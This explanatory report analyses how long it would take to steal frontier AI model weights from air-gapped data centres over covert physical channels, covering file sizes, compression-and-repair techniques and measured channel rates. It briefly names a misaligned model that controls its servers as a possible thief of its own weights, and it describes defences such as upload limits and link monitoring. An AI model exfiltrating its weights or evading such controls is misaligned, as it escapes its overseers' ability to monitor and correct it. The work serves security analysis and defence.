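# How long it would take to steal frontier model weights over covert physical channels

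## The argument that air-gapped weights are too large to leak

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone with a copy can run the model where its developer can't monitor it. Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments.

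One way to protect a model's weights is an air gap, which keeps the computers that hold them off every outside network. Small amounts of data can still leak out. Over the past two decades, researchers have shown that malicious code on an isolated computer can signal to a nearby receiver over covert physical channels, using radio emissions, light, sound, heat, magnetism or power draw. Could such a channel carry a frontier model's weights out of a building soon enough to make the theft worth attempting?

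The usual answer is no, because the file is too large. In its shortest form the argument is a division:

time = file size in bits ÷ channel rate in bits per second

In May 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. Its worked example is a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) stored in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per parameter. Eight bits make one byte, so the file is 70 gigabytes (GB), or 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits. Sending it at 5 kilobits per second (kbit/s) would take 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years. File sizes are usually given in bytes and channel speeds in bits, so it is easy to get this calculation wrong by a factor of eight.

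The 5 kbit/s is a leak rate that MIRI thinks an inspector could tolerate while policing an AI treaty, not a measured one. MIRI's scenario treats the data centre's owner as the suspected cheat. The 70 GB is also small for a frontier model, since these fill hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. One terabyte would take about 51 years at the same rate, while a channel a hundred times faster would move the 70 GB in 13 days. The formula therefore can't show whether weights are too large to leak until someone justifies the rate and model size used in it.

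It also assumes that the channel never stops and that every counted bit arrives intact. A channel that works only eight hours a day triples the calendar time, and error-correction bits reduce the useful rate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so the thief can't simply leave early with what has arrived.

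### Covert channels, side channels and the network

The standard definition of an air gap is slightly looser than the everyday one because it allows data to cross. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data move between them only by hand, as when a person carries a disk across a room. Few commercial models could be air-gapped full time, because paying customers need to reach them over the internet, and RAND lists that need as a constraint on isolating them. An air gap makes more sense for weights in storage or in internal use. In a similar scenario from MIRI, inspectors watch a few fibre links and try to close off every other way out.

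The idea of a covert channel is older than the research on air gaps. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described a program that varies its own workload so that a second program on the same machine can read a message from changes in the system's speed. The channel was covert because system load was not designed for communication. Lampson remarked that its data rate "may be very low", and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit the channel's capacity to avoid the overhead of blocking it. People who argue that weights are too large to leak likewise accept a channel if it is slow enough.

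In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *covert channel* essentially lets two cooperating parties pass information in breach of the security policy. NIST means a channel within one system, but the air-gap literature extends the term to channels between a sender inside the isolated machine and a receiver outside it.

Under NIST's *side channel* entry, an attacker infers a secret from incidental effects of a running program, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. The attacker has no cooperating sender. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, gave a textbook example in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). RSA encryption mixes multiplying with squaring, which draw different amounts of electricity, so an eavesdropper who tracks the power draw can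 work out the key. This method suits a short key, but a covert sender has a large advantage when the secret is long, because it chooses what to transmit and can encode it to be easy to receive. The term is sometimes used more loosely, and MIRI's post also counts deliberate signalling as a side channel.

Most work on stealing weights addresses theft over the network, which is a separate problem. Brown and colleagues imagine a compromised server that hides fragments of the weights in its answers to fake customers. They estimate the time using the same division as above, where the rate is the output each account receives, times the number of accounts, times the share of bits that can hide stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts an upper bound on how much could leave through such ordinary responses. An air gap removes that route, so the thief needs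 a physical channel instead.

### What the thief already has

Sending weights over a covert channel is only the last step of a theft. The thief first needs code running on a machine that can read the unencrypted weights, and a receiver close enough to pick up the signal.

*COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) describes how an attacker might get malicious code onto an air-gapped computer and a receiver near it. Malicious code has crossed air gaps before. The Agent.btz worm entered classified US military networks in 2008 on a USB drive, and the Stuxnet worm reached computers with no internet connection at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The receiver could be a phone carried past the machine by an employee or visitor, or a small device hidden nearby. In Guri's experiment, software alone changed the radio emissions of a computer's power supply by varying the load on the processor cores, and a phone with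 a cheap antenna about 2 metres away received up to 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes a quarter of a second and sending MIRI's 70 GB takes nearly 18 years. This research is mostly about stealing passwords, keys and short documents, for which the speed is ample.

All this applies to a fairly narrow group of thieves, those who can get code in but cannot get storage out. Nevo points out that people commonly use USB sticks to move data across air gaps, and that malware can enter on one stick and leave with the weights on the next. A thief who can do that doesn't need a radio signal that carries a thousand bits per second. The covert channel matters where guards search people for drives and staff control every removable disk, but a receiver can still be placed within range.

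The thief could be a foreign intelligence service, an employee with a grudge, or the model itself, if a misaligned system came to control the servers it runs on. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives both misuse and misalignment as reasons to keep weights from leaving. These thieves differ in patience and in what they can plant in the building, but a file of a given size takes equally long for any of them to send over the same channel. How likely any of them is to try is much less certain. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about side-channel attacks, which RAND defines to include leaked emanations.

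### The limit that physics sets

A laboratory demonstration shows that at least a certain rate is possible. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, gives the limit from the other side:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which data can cross without error. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the signal's frequency band, which determines how many separate pulses fit into a second. S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise. With less noise, the receiver can tell apart more levels in each pulse, and the logarithm converts that number of levels into bits.

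Engineers often state the ratio in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB means a signal 100 times stronger than the noise. With 100 kilohertz of bandwidth at 20 dB, the capacity is 100,000 × log₂(101), or about 666 kbit/s. MIRI does the same calculation for a power cable with a tenth of the bandwidth and gets a tenth of the rate. At 666 kbit/s, the 70 GB file would take under ten days to send.

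| Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity at 100 kHz | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB (1,000 to 1) | 997 kbit/s | 6.5 days |
| 20 dB (100 to 1) | 666 kbit/s | 9.7 days |
| 0 dB (equal power) | 100 kbit/s | 65 days |
| −20 dB (1 to 100) | 1.4 kbit/s | 12 years |

Doubling the bandwidth at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity. Extra power helps much less once the signal is strong. Going from 20 to 30 dB takes ten times the power but increases speed by only about 50%. When the signal is well below the noise, each further tenfold loss of signal cuts speed almost tenfold. A defender who adds shielding or noise wants to push the signal that far below the noise.

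Real equipment transmits data more slowly than a channel's theoretical capacity. Guri's channel used frequencies up to 60 kilohertz. If the received signal had equalled the noise across that band, the theorem would have allowed 60 kbit/s, sixty times the rate the experiment achieved. A gap like that partly reflects the physical limits of the power supply and partly how much effort went into the experiment, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

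### Six premises

The argument from size was first made about theft over networks. RAND's 2024 study assumes that frontier models reach terabytes and will keep growing, which makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Redwood Research proposed capping the total data that leaves a company's servers, so that even an intruder in full control of them could not get the weights out. It estimated about a 25% chance that this would cheaply stop every theft that does not bypass physical security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which covers covert channels through a monitoring device on a cluster's data links, says that stopping every single bit is probably futile but that the remaining risk "is not bulk data exfiltration". This reassurance applies only to weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,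 2026) notes that a brief conversation can give away some of the techniques behind a model.

Carried over to covert physical channels, the argument needs six premises.

1. The files are huge. MIRI's 70 GB is an illustration, and the size of a current frontier model has to replace it.
2. Nobody can shrink the files enough to matter. Brown and colleagues dispute this directly: they report that a thief willing to spend effort on repairing the model afterwards could compress it 16 to 100 times.
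3. Demonstrated channels are slow. Guri's 1,000 bits per second fits the premise, but it is one result among many. *SmartAttack* (2025) lists electromagnetic, optical, magnetic, vibration and thermal methods, and the list is still growing: *SPECTER* (2026), from October, signals by switching the power of USB devices.
4. Real data halls are worse than laboratories. A phone 2 metres from one computer is an easy case, and a hall full of metal racks and busy processors should weaken the signal and raise the noise.
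5. Many transmitters do not rescue the thief. If a thousand servers could each send a different slice of the file at Guri's rate without disturbing one another, the 70 GB would be out in six and a half days. The premise is that they cannot.
6. The thief's time is limited. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, so every extra month lowers the odds of finishing. A stolen model may also lose value while the thief waits.

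Errors in these premises multiply. A terabyte takes 51 years to send at 5 kbit/s, but if compression gained a factor of 16, a better channel a factor of 10 and parallel transmission a factor of 100, it would take about 28 hours. These factors are invented for illustration, though none looks absurd on its face. Even if one premise holds comfortably, the argument can fail if two others are far off.

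The third premise concerns the victim's stock components, which produce radio waves or sound only as a by-product of their work. It does not cover a purpose-built transmitter hidden in a server. The fastest channels in MIRI's survey, at megabits per second, use purpose-built devices. MIRI also warns that an optical fibre is thin enough to hide inside practically any solid object. A hidden fibre could run at the speed of an ordinary data link, for which a terabyte is not a large file.

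## How many bits a copy of the weights needs

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters times the average number of bits used to store each one. Public copies of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, follow this rule closely. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* lists versions from 543.6 gibibytes (GiB) at 4.549 bits per parameter down to 218.9 GiB at 1.832 bits (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte). Dividing either file's size in bits by its bits per parameter gives about 1.03 trillion parameters.

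Moonshot's later Kimi K3 is a better stand-in for a frontier model. Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes (TB). This full-size file is 1.248 × 10¹³ bits, or about 4.46 bits per parameter. Most of it is in MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Some layers stay at 16 bits, which raises the average.

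In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the weights at about 5.6 TB in a 16-bit format and 1.4 TB in a 4-bit one. Both figures are the parameter count times 16 or 4 bits, so a real 4-bit file would probably be somewhat larger, as K3's is. The model is good enough to be a realistic example. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

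K3 and K3.1 Pro are mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the active part as 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. A thief can't copy only the active part, because it changes from token to token. In each of 92 layers, a small routing network scores 896 blocks of weights (the experts) and sends the token through 16 of them, so one token uses 1,472 of the model's 82,432 experts. Developers usually train such models to spread tokens across the experts, so no small fixed set of experts handles most of the computation. A copy for one narrow purpose might work without some experts, but how many is unclear.

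### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts. Outsiders usually estimate them from the speed and price of the service, and these estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer size from how many obscure facts a model knows. A model cannot work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so if it reliably knows the year, it must have stored it, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and fitted a line to the scores of open-weight models against the logarithm of their parameter counts. The line converts a closed model's score into an estimated size.

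The first version, from April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion. The estimate circulated widely, and two researchers then reran Li's code. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, their critique, identifies two main problems. First, the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised small models' scores the most, which flattened the fitted line and inflated the estimates for the highest-scoring models. Second, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or wrong, in the researchers' judgment. With both problems corrected, the estimate falls to about 1.5 trillion.

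The two researchers did not want readers to trust their estimate either. Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". A revised version of the paper drops 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and estimates 4.7 trillion parameters.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | 90% interval | File at 4.46 bits per parameter |
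|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion | 5.4 TB |
| *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion | 0.8 TB |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15 trillion | 2.6 TB |

The estimates vary this much because the score changes slowly with size. In the revised fit, ten times as many parameters add only about 16 percentage points, so a shift of five points doubles the estimated size. The estimate is also too low for a model that often declines to answer. The revised estimates for Claude Opus fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Kimi K2.5 is known to have 1.04 trillion parameters, but the April method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one gave 0.68 trillion.

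K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fall inside both of the later intervals, so 1.56 TB is a reasonable middle guess for a closed frontier model. The true figure could easily be three times larger or smaller, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The size also depends on the storage format. Brown and colleagues assume a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which comes to 3.6 TB. That is more than twice the size of K3's file, for a model with fewer parameters.

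Li's data also give some support to the view that a thief needs all of a mixture-of-experts model. Across 41 such models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41%, which suggests that the facts are spread over all the experts. According to the critique, the active counts cover a narrow range, which makes them look like a worse predictor than they are. In the original data, the typical error in predicted size was 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones.

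### Shrinking the file without retraining

Lossless compression, the kind that zip files use, lets the original numbers be recovered exactly. It saves more space when the stored bits are more predictable. BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its exponent (its rough size) and seven for its finer digits. Trained weights cluster around zero in something like a bell curve, so nearly all of them share a handful of exponents. For an exact bell curve, the exponent carries about 2.5 bits of information, while the sign and finer digits are close to random and still need about eight bits. The compressed file then needs about 10.5 bits per weight, a saving of roughly a third.

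For K3 at 16 bits, that would cut 5.6 TB to about 3.7 TB, which is still more than twice the size of the file Moonshot published. By the same calculation, compressing the published file in this way would save only a few percent, because MXFP4 has only 16 codes for a weight, and weights that follow a bell curve use most of them fairly often.

Larger savings require discarding information. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, so that a short code can represent it. Two bits, for example, allow four values. K3's MXFP4 is already a quantized format, and Moonshot trained the model with this rounding from the fine-tuning stage onward so that it could adapt to the lost precision. A thief who starts from this file therefore already has much of the saving that quantization usually provides.

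Others have published smaller copies. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the routed experts at an average of 2.5 bits per weight and nearly everything else at 16, for a total of 965 GB (899 GiB). The conversion took 35 to 40 minutes on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, so ordinary quantization would not much delay a thief who had to compress the model inside the victim's data centre.

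QuantTrio measured the error in the weights. It is 4% of a typical weight's size at 4 bits, about 18% at 3 bits and 45% at 2 bits. The 4-bit error is so low partly because Moonshot had already rounded the weights to 4 bits. The copy loads and generates text, but QuantTrio published no benchmark scores for it, and weight error alone is a poor measure of how well a model works.

Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports the size and top-1 accuracy of two smaller copies of the model, where top-1 accuracy is how often a copy's most likely next token matches the original's. The "2-bit" copy takes up 861 GB and has an accuracy of about 90%. The "1-bit" copy takes up 594 GB and has an accuracy of 78.9%. With 2.8 trillion parameters, these sizes work out to about 2.5 and 1.7 bits per parameter, so the names are only approximate.

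Top-1 accuracy is hard to interpret. If mismatches were independent, a copy that agreed with the original on 90% of tokens would reproduce its next 32 tokens only about 3% of the time. But a different continuation isn't necessarily worse, since a different word is often just as good and a program can be correct in many ways. Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* acknowledges that top-1 accuracy is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use and introduces a test that compares 32-token continuations.

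*Kimi K3 GGUF* describes the smallest copy, a 330 GB file that contains every expert at about 0.94 bits per parameter. The uploader reports that it scores 79.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, compared with 85% for the full model, and 92.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 96%. The uploader reports no loss on two easier tests, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (school-level word problems).

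The uploader has not published the method. The 330 GB file is labeled IQ1_S, and AtomicChat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* gives about 1.56 bits per weight and 540 GB for its own copy of K3 under the same label. At 1.56 bits per weight, 330 GB has room for only about 1.7 trillion weights. Unless the label is misleading, the method probably removes or merges part of each expert as well as rounding. If it works, that would be a second way to shrink the file, but the evidence so far is one uploader's benchmark results.

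| Copy of Kimi K3 | Size | Bits per parameter | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's release | 1,560 GB | 4.46 | the original |
| QuantTrio | 965 GB | 2.76 | weight error only |
| Unsloth, "2-bit" | 861 GB | 2.46 | about 90% top-1 accuracy |
| Unsloth, "1-bit" | 594 GB | 1.70 | 78.9% top-1 accuracy |
| *Kimi K3 GGUF* | 330 GB | 0.94 | MMLU 79.5%, original 85% |

### Compressing hard and repairing later

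All of these copies have to run as they are, because someone who downloads a quantized model wants to use it straight away, on less hardware than the original needs. A thief needs the file to be small only in transit and can spend weeks restoring it afterwards. Brown and colleagues built a compression method around this difference.

The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a codebook, which is a list of typical groups. With eight weights to a group and 256 entries in the codebook, one 8-bit index stands for eight weights, which comes to one bit per weight plus the space needed to store the codebook. The method then repeats the procedure on the leftover errors, for one to four rounds, and adds a scaling factor for each group. After receiving the codes, the thief expands them into a full set of ordinary weights and trains the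 model further to repair the damage from compression. Unlike in conventional methods, which also use some retraining, the retrained weights don't have to fit back into the compressed format.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with AQLM, a leading conventional method. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better. Guessing would score 25 on MMLU.

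| Model and bits per parameter | MMLU, new method | MMLU, AQLM | Loss, new method | Loss, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 56.5 | | 3.28 | |
| 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 3.33 | 3.65 |
| 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 3.69 | 6.39 |
| 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 4.27 | 8.49 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 70.5 | | 2.55 | |
| 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 2.81 | 2.74 |
| 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 3.16 | 3.28 |
| 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

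At 1.15 bits per weight, AQLM reduces the smaller model to guessing, while the new method loses only 1.6 points on MMLU. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. When they gave the same retraining to a model with random weights, it scored no better than chance. The retraining therefore didn't teach the model its answers from scratch, and the stolen bits must have carried most of what the exam tests.

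Their description of this as compression without reduced performance goes too far, though. The loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, therefore rose by about 50%. That increase is also more than half the gap between the original 1.5-billion and 7-billion models. MMLU scores seem not to reflect a good deal of the damage.

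The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse, losing 22 points on MMLU at 1.5 bits per parameter, even though the smaller model was compressed further, to 1.15 bits. The two experiments aren't comparable, because Qwen2-1.5B was retrained on 1 billion tokens and Qwen2-7B on only 50 million, about ninety times fewer per parameter. Qwen2-7B may have been harder to compress, or it may just have needed more retraining.

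How much retraining K3 would need depends on how the repair scales. The small model got about two-thirds of a token of retraining per parameter, and at that ratio K3 would need nearly 1.9 trillion tokens. Few besides a state or a large company could manage a training run that size. If the repair scales with the original training data instead, it would take little compute, since the billion tokens used to retrain the small model were about 0.014% of the 7 trillion in Qwen2's pre-training. Nobody can tell from two small models which scaling is closer to the truth.

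The repair may also not restore what makes a current model valuable. Brown and colleagues retrained on general web text and a public set of instructions. Much of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of domains, and a thief doesn't have those training environments. An exam score and a loss on web text don't show whether a repaired model could still work through a long programming task. Compression might damage this kind of skill either more or less than it damages general knowledge.

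Defenders could try to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce the correlations between rows of its weights, which made the compressed copy 3 to 10% larger. Sending it over a covert channel would take longer by about the same percentage.

### The claim of 0.1 bits per parameter

Brown and colleagues base the 100-fold end of their range on a different kind of evidence, the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between original and compressed weights. They compressed models of several sizes and found that larger models in the Pythia family had smaller errors. The error for Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter. They conclude that 160-fold compression may be possible for that model, but they lacked the resources to run full evaluations of it.

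The mean squared error can be misleading because it is not adjusted for the size of the weights, which are usually smaller in wider networks. If the weights are tiny, even a file that replaced every weight with zero would have a tiny error. QuantTrio's figures avoid this problem because they give the error relative to the size of the weights.

Information theory gives a rough lower limit on the error. For independent numbers from a bell curve, no method that uses b bits per number can bring the typical relative error below 2⁻ᵇ. At 2 bits the limit is 25%, well under the 45% that QuantTrio's simple rounding reached, so better methods have room to reduce the error. At 1.15 bits it is 45%, and QuantTrio's copy generates text with that much error in its 2-bit layers. At 0.1 bits it is 93%, so almost nothing of the individual weights survives.

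Real weights aren't independent draws from a bell curve, and a method that found enough structure in them could beat these limits. Retraining can also make up for errors in the weights. But the downstream results Brown and colleagues do have at low bit rates are less encouraging. At 0.58 bits per parameter, almost six times the storage, Qwen2-1.5B scored 8 points lower on MMLU and its loss rose by a full unit. Their estimates of theft time assume 32-fold compression, or 0.5 bits per parameter, which is slightly more compression than that experiment tested.

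### How much the weights have to store

Another way to check how far a model's weights can be compressed is to consider how much knowledge they store. If K3 stores a certain number of bits of knowledge, no smaller file can contain all of it.

Li cites two measurements of how much information a parameter can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues separated memorised data from general patterns and found about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* adds that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for mixture-of-experts models was lower, about 1.4 bits. For K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, these figures give 700 GB, 1,260 GB and 490 GB respectively.

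At 1.15 bits per parameter, K3 would be about 403 GB, which is below all three capacities. At 0.1 bits it would be 35 GB, a fourteenth of the lowest. Models can reach these capacities under favourable training, and K3 may hold less. But if K3 is close to full, the 403 GB copy must lose some knowledge and the 35 GB copy must lose nearly all of it.

Losing facts may not matter much to the thief, because a stolen model could look them up with a search engine. Li separates factual knowledge, which has to take up space, from procedural skills such as reasoning and following instructions, which may compress much better. The 330 GB copy of K3 is consistent with this, since it lost more on MMLU, which draws on knowledge, than on mathematics or coding. However, the coding and mathematics tests, HumanEval and GSM8K, are easy for a model like K3, so they would not reveal a moderate loss of skill.

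Some evidence from newly trained models supports the same conclusion. The "densing law" holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of benchmark performance halves about every three and a half months. The critique calls the underlying result suspicious on several grounds, but small models have clearly improved a great deal. This doesn't show that an existing large model can be compressed to the size of a small one, but it does mean that a thief could download a good small model instead. In K3's own storage format, 35 GB would hold a model of about 63 billion parameters, and anyone can download good open models of that size. The 0.1-bit copy would have to outperform them to be worth stealing.

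### A thief who already has the base model

Companies often build a new model by training an existing one further. A thief who already has the earlier version needs only the difference between the two sets of weights. For example, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training K3, whose weights are public. If Moonshot had done this in secret on an air-gapped cluster, a thief would have had to send only the difference between K3.1 Pro and K3.

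The limit of 2⁻ᵇ on relative error also applies to the difference between two sets of weights, so a small change can still need a large file. If every weight moved slightly and independently of the others, sending those movements with 45% relative error would take 1.15 bits per parameter, however small they were. Changes take fewer bits to send when they are concentrated in a few weights or follow a simple pattern.

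Some training methods guarantee such a pattern. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. K3's experts use matrices of roughly 3,584 by 3,072, or 11 million numbers. At rank 16, the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide and together hold only 16 × (3,584 + 3,072), or about 106,000 numbers. Extended to the whole model, that would be around 27 billion numbers, or 54 GB at 16 bits each, and the thief could quantize them to shrink the file further. This is close to the size of the 0.1-bit file, and there is much less reason to doubt that it would work.

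But a large training run may not produce such a simple change. Moonshot AI describes the post-training of K3.1 Pro as substantially larger than K3's, and 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro also replaces some of the full-attention layers with sparse-attention layers. The new layers may have weights with no direct counterpart in K3. The difference for K3.1 Pro could be anywhere from a few tens of gigabytes to the size of a compressed copy of the whole model.

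For a closed lab's flagship model, the thief would first have to steal a base model, and the next release might not build on it. Li looked for shared ancestry by comparing wrong answers to obscure questions, since models with related weights tend to make the same mistakes. By this test, each release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 looks like a retrained model instead of an update to its predecessor. According to the critique, such comparisons may be unreliable between companies but are probably more reliable within one. If the test is right, a copy of GPT-5 would have been little help in stealing GPT-5.5. The greater risk is to organisations that fine-tune open models on secret data, and to labs that keep training from a checkpoint after a thief has copied it.

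### Three file sizes

Without a head start, the thief has to send a whole model. The calculations for K3 are:

- Full-size file: 1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.248 × 10¹³ bits
- Strongly compressed file: 2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 1.15 = 3.22 × 10¹² bits
- Speculative minimum: 2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.1 = 2.8 × 10¹¹ bits

| File | Size | Reduction from Moonshot's release | Time at 5 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
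| Full-size | 1.56 TB | none | 79 years |
| Strongly compressed | 403 GB | 3.9 times | 20 years |
| Speculative minimum | 35 GB | 45 times | 1.8 years |

The reductions are smaller than the 16 to 100 times reported by Brown and colleagues, who start from a 16-bit model. K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits, and the two compressed files would be 14 and 160 times smaller than that. These larger factors apply to a lab that keeps its weights only at 16 bits, but stealing the uncompressed weights from that lab would also take 3.6 times as long as the table shows.

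The full-size file is the best supported of the three sizes, since anyone can download it and run the model. It may not represent closed models well, because they could be several times larger or smaller. All three sizes are proportional to the parameter count, so using the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 would raise each by about 70%.

The strongly compressed file is an extrapolation from a model with nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters. The 330 GB copy of K3 makes the extrapolation more believable but isn't conclusive, because the method is unpublished and the only scores come from the uploader. Unsloth's 594 GB copy differs from the original on about a fifth of tokens, although nobody retrained it after compression. A thief with a large computing budget could probably get a useful model out of 403 GB. That model would likely lose some of the original's knowledge, and how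 much of the original's skill at long tasks it would keep is unknown.

No one has shown a working model at the speculative minimum. The case for it rests on weight error in a single model, and the minimum conflicts with every measurement of how much a parameter stores. It is still useful as an assumption that deliberately favors the thief, because if a channel is too slow to send even 35 GB, better compression is unlikely to make the theft feasible.

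## Data rates that covert channels have reached

Published rates for software-only channels, which use an unmodified component of the victim's machine as the transmitter, range from one bit per hour to 300,000 bits per second. The rates differ by a factor of about a billion, mostly because programs can switch some physical effects between states much faster than others. Each pulse, or symbol, is a period in which the effect stays in one state. Doubling the number of possible states adds only one bit per symbol, so a fast channel needs short symbols.

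### How fast each effect can switch

Heat is the slowest channel because it has to diffuse through metal and air. In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) set two desktop computers side by side and ran one at full load while the other read its own built-in temperature sensors, which register steps of 1 °C. The hot computer took one and a half to three minutes to warm its own case by 1 °C. A computer right beside it registered a 1 °C rise after three minutes. Each further centimetre between them added about 20 seconds, and beyond 40 cm the second computer registered nothing. The channel carried 1 to 8 bits per hour.

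A finer sensor would not change much. If the temperature could rise and fall once every three minutes, the bandwidth would be about 0.0056 hertz. The Shannon–Hartley theorem would then allow only a tenth of a bit per second, even for a signal a million times stronger than the noise. *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2022) lists a later thermal channel that used a phone as the receiver and reached 0.03 bit/s. At that rate, the full-size file would take 13 million years to send.

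Sound can carry data much faster than heat, but secure computers often have no loudspeaker, so researchers have used other parts that make noise. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, used the cooling fans. A fan hums at a pitch equal to its number of blades times its revolutions per second, so malware can change the pitch by changing the fan's speed, and a phone in the room can record it. A fan takes seconds to change speed because of its inertia. In the fastest test, eight bits took 32 seconds to reach a phone 1 metre away, or 900 bits per hour. At 4 and 8 metres the rate was 600 bits per hour. The comparison by Zhan and colleagues also includes the moving arm of a hard disk, at 3 bit/s, and ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers, at 230 bit/s over 11 metres.

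Power draw responds faster, because a processor needs more current as soon as it works harder. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) varied a processor's workload and read the signal from the mains wiring. A tap on the cable that fed the computer received 1,000 bit/s, while a tap at the building's main electrical panel received only 10 bit/s. The transmitter needs only software, but the thief has to attach hardware to the wiring to receive the signal. A power supply smooths out the fastest changes in load, and the PowerHammer signal stayed below 24 kilohertz.

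Two experiments from 2026 used power to send data in other ways. *Bit2Watt*, which is mainly about how GPU workloads can disturb electrical equipment, includes a test that varied a GPU's load in one rhythm for 0 and another for 1. Each bit lasted 10 milliseconds, for a rate of 100 bit/s, and a 50-bit test sequence arrived without errors. *SPECTER*, which switches the power to USB devices, reached at most 1 bit/s with any peripheral. Sending data through a phone's charging state took four to five seconds per bit.

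A magnetic field changes almost instantly with the current that produces it, so the speed of a magnetic channel depends on how quickly a program can vary the current. Earlier experiments varied it by switching a processor between busy and idle, which gave signals of only a few hertz and rates of around 10 bit/s. Xiao, Feng and Han (2026), in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, reached 133 bit/s with MagWhisper, which varies the current to a GPU hundreds of times a second.

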